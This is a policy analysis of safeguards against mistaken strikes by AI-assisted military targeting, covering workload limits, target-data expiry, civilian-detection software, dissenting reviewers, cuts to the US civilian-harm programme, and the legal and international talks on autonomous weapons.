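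Detailed logs could also make the crumple zone worse. Software automatically records an analyst's click to the second, but the decision to halve the number of analysts may survive only in an email or in someone's memory. Investigators who rely on the logs will therefore learn most about the analyst, who has the least power. To avoid this, a military would have to preserve orders about how fast to work, staffing decisions and the test results that leaders saw before they put the system into service, and store them all where the unit under investigation can't alter them.

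## Safeguards and the evidence for each

Proposed safeguards for preventing mistaken strikes include limits on analysts' workload, software that looks for civilians, staff whose job is to object, and new laws. Nobody appears to have published a trial showing that any of these reduces civilian deaths. The evidence comes from laboratory tasks, past strikes that a safeguard might have prevented, and officers who have used such safeguards.

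### Workload limits and minimum review times

The most direct remedy for overload is to limit how many cases one person judges in a shift. The software would queue further cases until someone had time for them. The simple model of Kaza and colleagues' radar task supports the idea, because an overloaded operator in the model did slightly worse than the machine. A 1988 U.S. law led to a similar limit in medicine, of 100 cervical smear slides per person in 24 hours, after newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers.

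If each analyst may review only a set number of cases an hour, the delay depends on how many analysts there are. At five minutes each, 300 houses would take one analyst 25 hours, or about three shifts, but eight analysts just over three hours. Unreviewed cases also have to wait. If they go ahead on the software's output alone, the limit only increases the number of strikes nobody checked. A commander who can raise the limit will be most tempted to do so on the first day of a war, when the queue is longest.

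A minimum review time is meant to prevent approvals like the 20-second ones an Israeli officer described. The software would keep the approval button inactive for, say, three minutes. The evidence for this safeguard is weaker. Hurried people in the luggage-screening experiment searched less of each image, so giving analysts more time might help. But staff watched the aid worker's car in Kabul for eight hours and only grew more confident, and an analyst can wait three minutes without reviewing the target. It would be better to give analysts a task during the wait, such as opening the newest image and writing down the best evidence that the target is civilian.

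Supervisors could test whether analysts really examine each proposed target by adding known civilian houses to the queue and counting how many the analysts approve. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. In live operations, the system would have to remove the houses before any order reached a crew, and one failure could kill a family, so it would be much safer to try this in exercises.

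A three-minute minimum for reviewing a target makes little sense for a truck that will leave in four minutes, and none for a missile heading towards a ship. The rule therefore needs exceptions, and staff will probably apply them too broadly. U.S. planners in Mosul once reclassified a house as a weapons factory, which let them avoid a higher-level review, and calling a target "urgent" would be even easier.

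### Expiry dates on target data

An expiry date on target records would address the failure reported at Minab, where commanders bypassed warnings about old records. Each record would show when someone last verified the target. After a set period, the software would not match the target with a weapon until a person had compared new imagery with old and signed the result.

The case for a block rather than a warning is strong but depends on one strike and on unnamed officials' accounts of it. The work a block would require is easier to estimate. Suppose a database holds 10,000 fixed targets, each check takes two hours and records expire after 90 days. Keeping all the records current would take 20,000 hours a quarter, or about 40 full-time analysts. Checking only the targets that commanders want to strike would take far less time, but much of that work would fall in the last days before a war.

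Renewal could become a formality. Staff reportedly looked at the Minab site several times after 2019 without correcting the database, so a signature alone wouldn't have saved the school. The check has to include a specific question, such as whether anyone has built a fence, an entrance or a playground since the last picture. Someone also needs the power to override the block in an emergency, but a second officer should have to agree and give a reason, because a block that can be overridden with one click is just another warning.

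Expiry should apply only to records that permit an attack. A hospital on the no-strike list shouldn't lose its protection because nobody has reviewed its entry for 90 days.

### Software that looks for civilians

In its work on using AI to reduce civilian harm, CNA proposed four kinds of alert as promising places to start, based on how civilians had been harmed in past operations. The last column of the table adds some likely weaknesses.

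| What the software would detect | Mistake it could prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| People who have appeared near the target | A crew fixates on the target and misses a passer-by | The person is under a roof or arrives after release |
| Differences between the imagery behind the collateral damage estimate and newer imagery | A building has filled up since staff made the estimate | Families arrive on foot and leave nothing visible outside |
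| A tracked vehicle that is no longer the original one | Staff follow a civilian vehicle after a swap | The two vehicles look alike |
| Protected symbols such as a red cross or red crescent | A crew overlooks the marking on a clinic or ambulance | The site has no marking, or fighters are misusing one |

These alerts use techniques that already existed when CNA wrote, and CNA reports that Australian forces had found symbol recognition useful in field experiments. CNA's own test was to review the 2021 Kabul strike and ask which tools might have helped. That is a reasonable first step, but it is easy to identify a useful alert once you know what went wrong. An alert about new people might have drawn attention to the child in the courtyard, but the swapped-vehicle alert would not have helped, because the drones followed the same car all day.

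The software would run in seconds, so most of the delay would come from checking its alarms. In a hypothetical example, a command plans 200 strikes a day, and unexpected civilians are present at 10 of the sites. An alert that catches 80% of those cases and raises a false alarm at 20% of the other sites would produce 8 true alarms and 38 false ones. Checking all 46 at two minutes each would take staff about an hour and a half, which is well worth it to find eight groups of civilians. But after a week of mostly false alarms, staff may stop looking carefully. They may also take the absence of an alarm as proof that a house is empty, even though the alert missed two of the ten groups.

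CNA doubted that militaries would want tools for reducing civilian harm. It saw none trying to acquire capabilities for that purpose, and noted that militaries bought precision weapons to hit targets more effectively.

Palantir's Collateral Concern Check, which finds civilian sites near a target, is close to what CNA had in mind. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it always searches the global no-strike list, and commanders can require several checks during the targeting process. A separate Palantir application can show the user possible civilians detected by AI to confirm or reject.

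The vendor made these claims at a trade exhibition, and the magazine gives no figures for how many schools the tool misses or how long a check takes. The customer also chooses the distance, the additional data and the number of checks, so a rushed commander could satisfy the requirement by checking a small area around the target against one old list. At Minab, a search of a public map might have found the school even if an outdated no-strike list omitted it.

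The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes a prototype assistant, built by the Pentagon's own protection staff, that helps staff analyse data about civilians during operations. In an Army exercise it reportedly cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97%, which would reduce a ten-hour job to 18 minutes. If the assessments are as good as before, staff could make them for short-notice strikes that now get none. But the published figure covers only time, and a quick assessment that misses a shelter could be worse than none if it reassures the commander.

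### People whose job is to disagree

Software alerts do little to correct a team that has already decided what it is looking at. A dissenting reviewer, sometimes called a red team, argues that the target is civilian and looks for evidence the others have ignored. The Air Force's inspector general recommended such a role after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

A reviewer assigned to object to every strike may soon be easy to ignore. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues also found that people thought more originally when they faced someone who really disagreed than when they faced someone assigned to play the part. Giving the reviewer separate information, such as reports from aid workers or knowledge of local customs, could make the disagreement real.

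The reviewer also needs some power over the decision. Before the March 2016 strike in west Mosul, one participant correctly objected that the children probably lived at the site, but the strike went ahead anyway. A rule that an unanswered objection pauses the strike, or sends it to a more senior officer, would have forced someone to address the objection. Doing so could take minutes or hours, so the rule suits a house under surveillance better than a truck about to leave. A reviewer whose promotion depends on the commander may also learn to object only to strikes that the commander already doubts.

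Civilian-protection staff at U.S. regional commands sometimes acted as a red team and pushed back on strikes, according to *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation published by Defense One. Most of those staff have since gone.

### The American civilian-harm programme and its cuts

The staff belonged to the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which the Pentagon set out in an August 2022 action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by September 2025. The programme was meant to fix failures that earlier investigations kept finding, such as poor knowledge of where civilians were and poor records of who had died. CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war, notes that every combatant command had staff to advise its commander. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence handled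 training, research and data.

The programme was already late before it was cut. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four. Fifteen of its components had trouble hiring qualified people, and the committee in charge didn't decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. The Inspector General lists no committee meetings after that month.

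In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked top commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office near Washington, and closing the programme. According to Defense One, nine chose the smallest cut and two rejected all three options. The cuts that followed were much deeper:

| Part of the programme | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Staff across the military | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
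| Protection centre | 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 16, or 10 by another account | 1 |
| Database of civilian harm | Due to start in October 2025 | Funding ended |

The commanders' support is the best evidence that the programme worked. Hegseth reportedly expected them to endorse the cuts, so they had little to gain from defending it. Central Command warned that losing the staff would mean an "increased risk of target misidentification". The commanders' views are still opinion, though, and nobody has published how many strikes the staff changed or stopped. The Army's civilian leadership called the programme redundant.

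Casualty figures can't settle the disagreement. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) gives the Pentagon's count for 2025 as 153 civilians killed and 243 injured. Defense One attributes all of these casualties to the Yemen campaign that spring. But the campaign took place while the programme was still being dismantled, and a new air war would probably have raised the toll anyway.

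More staff might not have helped if commanders had excluded them from decisions. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. Another said the centre was "boxed out" when it tried to examine the Yemen strikes.

Saving money is a poor reason for the cuts. Officials told Defense One that all the civilian-protection work cost about $80 million a year, and that the centre accounted for only $7 million. The delay caused by the staff's reviews is harder to judge, because nobody has published how long they held up strikes.

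Congress requires the Pentagon to run the centre and to have a policy on civilian casualties. In May 2026 the inspector general concluded that the department might not comply with that policy, and asked for a plan to meet the law. The Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that the department needed a plan. According to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*, the Pentagon had sent Congress a repeal proposal in May 2025, and Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader that the military was already breaking the law.

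The programme may partly return. In April 2026 the policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed 70 full-time staff, about 35% of the old total, and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff, which would bring it closer to the Navy and Air Force. At that size, the plan is roughly the option that most commanders had picked a year earlier. It was still a proposal in late August. The following month, allied governments met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians, but the United States, which had co-founded the group, sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

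### Human control or human command

Many proposed rules are based on "meaningful human control", a phrase campaigners introduced in 2013 in the debate over autonomous weapons. Definitions vary, but most require a person who understands what the system is doing, has time to judge and can stop it. This safeguard is meant to prevent people from approving targets without real judgement. It could delay a decision by anything from seconds to hours, depending on the definition.

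Devitt has proposed a rival, "meaningful human command", for operations that move too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. Commanders would write an "advance control directive" before the fighting, setting out what a system may do and when. She compares it to the instructions patients leave for doctors in case they can no longer speak for themselves. The approach is attractive because people can think carefully beforehand, when they have time, and the directive adds no delay during the attack.

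Commanders who set limits in advance cannot foresee every convoy of refugees. They can also loosen those limits, as Israel did when it sharply raised its casualty thresholds at the start of the war in Gaza. Human command through such limits is a sensible way to govern a ship's defence against missiles, where nobody could check each one. It is a bad substitute for looking at a house before attacking it, because there is usually time for that control and the military has to decide whether to provide it.

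Neither phrase has much evidence to support it, because there is no agreed way to measure either. One possible test would be to run an exercise at the pace of a real war, give a team some targets that the organizers know are wrong, and count how many it stops. A team that stopped two in ten would have little meaningful control, regardless of the rank of the officer who approved the targets.

### The gap in the Pentagon's directive

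The Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. This review addresses the risk of inadequately tested weapons, and it delays their entry into service without slowing individual strikes.

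Software that recommends targets generally falls outside that review, because a person then orders an ordinary aircraft or missile to attack. Several senior officials might have to approve a drone that picks its own target, but might not have to approve a program that proposes 1,000 targets a day for people to accept in seconds. Other rules, including the law of war and the Pentagon's principles for AI, still apply, but they don't require the same review.

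The Pentagon could extend the review to any software that nominates targets, and require error rates measured in places like those where it will be used. But software changes often. A review of the March version would provide little evidence about the one running in June, so the military would have to repeat at least some of the tests after each major update.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. It would do little to prevent hurried approvals, since a person authorised the strikes in Kabul and Minab. The bill will lapse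 unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

### Stopping after grave harm

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues for a rule that would halt the use of a targeting system after grave civilian harm until someone had audited it. The rule wouldn't save the first victims, but it could prevent a repeat, which matters because a bad database or a faulty update can affect hundreds of targets.

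A complete halt would be very disruptive. Switching off Maven after Minab could have forced staff back to slower methods that they no longer had the people to use. A narrower halt seems much more practical. Commanders could have suspended strikes on fixed targets with outdated records and continued the others.

The rule also depends on the military noticing the harm. The Intercept reports that Admiral Cooper of Central Command said in May that he knew of one active civilian casualty investigation arising from 13,629 munitions. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. If only the military's own findings could trigger a halt, halts would almost never happen, and commanders would have a new reason not to investigate. Allowing credible outside reports to trigger at least a quick audit would help, although an enemy could then try to stop attacks by reporting invented deaths.

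### Restrictions set by suppliers

A company can also refuse to let a military use its software in certain ways. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August.

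A supplier's restriction on how the military uses its model doesn't slow work in an operations centre, but it is a fragile protection for civilians because the government can punish the supplier or buy from a competitor. Anthropic's conditions also wouldn't have prevented the use most relevant to targeting decisions, since the military was already using Claude inside Maven to help people choose targets.

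### International talks

The main international negotiations concern autonomous weapons and take place under the UN treaty on conventional weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. At a review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, the states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they instead gave an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The states will decide afterwards whether it is binding.

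*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of a treaty kept weakening their text to win over the two countries. At about 2 a.m. the draft still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were gone by 3:30, after Russia reportedly objected. Løvold, who supports a treaty, considers the result close to worthless. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward".

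Løvold's pessimism seems better founded, because the same countries can block a binding text in 2028. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating binding rules. Supporters could therefore write a treaty in another forum, as governments did with landmines in 1997. The largest military powers might not join, but the treaty could still influence their allies and suppliers.

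Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover most of the systems used to choose targets, because decision-support systems leave the final decision to a person. A government could comply fully and still let analysts approve a name every twenty seconds.

The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and limits on the rest. It said it "regrets" the outcome in Geneva. It wants decision-support software to help people make legal judgements without replacing them, which in practice means giving people the time, training and information to question an output. These conditions are sensible, but the Red Cross can't enforce them.

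The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea launched in The Hague in 2023, cover decision support as well as weapons. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its list of principles, and the United States and China did not. The principles aren't binding. Their main use may be to give willing militaries a common list of things to test before they rely on a system.

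### The objection that delay also kills

Many officers object that every safeguard gives the enemy time. Retired general David Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that strict rules once made U.S. forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and he suggested that people died as a result.

Checking a target before a strike can lead to more deaths than it prevents if the delay lets the target escape. Suppose a ten-minute check lets one rocket launcher in 20 escape, and each one that escapes later kills four people. The delay then leads to an average of 0.2 deaths per check. If the check also prevents one mistaken strike in every 50 checks, and each such strike would have killed six civilians, it prevents an average of only 0.12 deaths. These figures are invented, but they show why a single rule for all targets would be a mistake. For a building that can't move and isn't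 about to be used in an attack, the delay adds almost no risk, so the same check is clearly worth making.

Waiting can also work in the middle of a fight. Houston Cantwell, now a retired brigadier general, was flying an F-16 over Afghanistan in 2010 when fighters in a town opened fire on an Army convoy. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings they were shooting from. He waited because the bombs would also have destroyed nearby houses, and the fire didn't seem to be hurting anyone. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions. If soldiers had been dying, waiting would have been much harder to defend.

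Deptula also argues that tools built for counter-insurgency would help little in a war with China, where he expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day. He thinks the most valuable targets would be invasion forces and commanders in deep bunkers, far from civilians. A defence official replied in the same article that speed itself raises the risk to civilians and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. Minab also counts against Deptula's view, because the United States was fighting another state's armed forces and the school stood beside a naval base.
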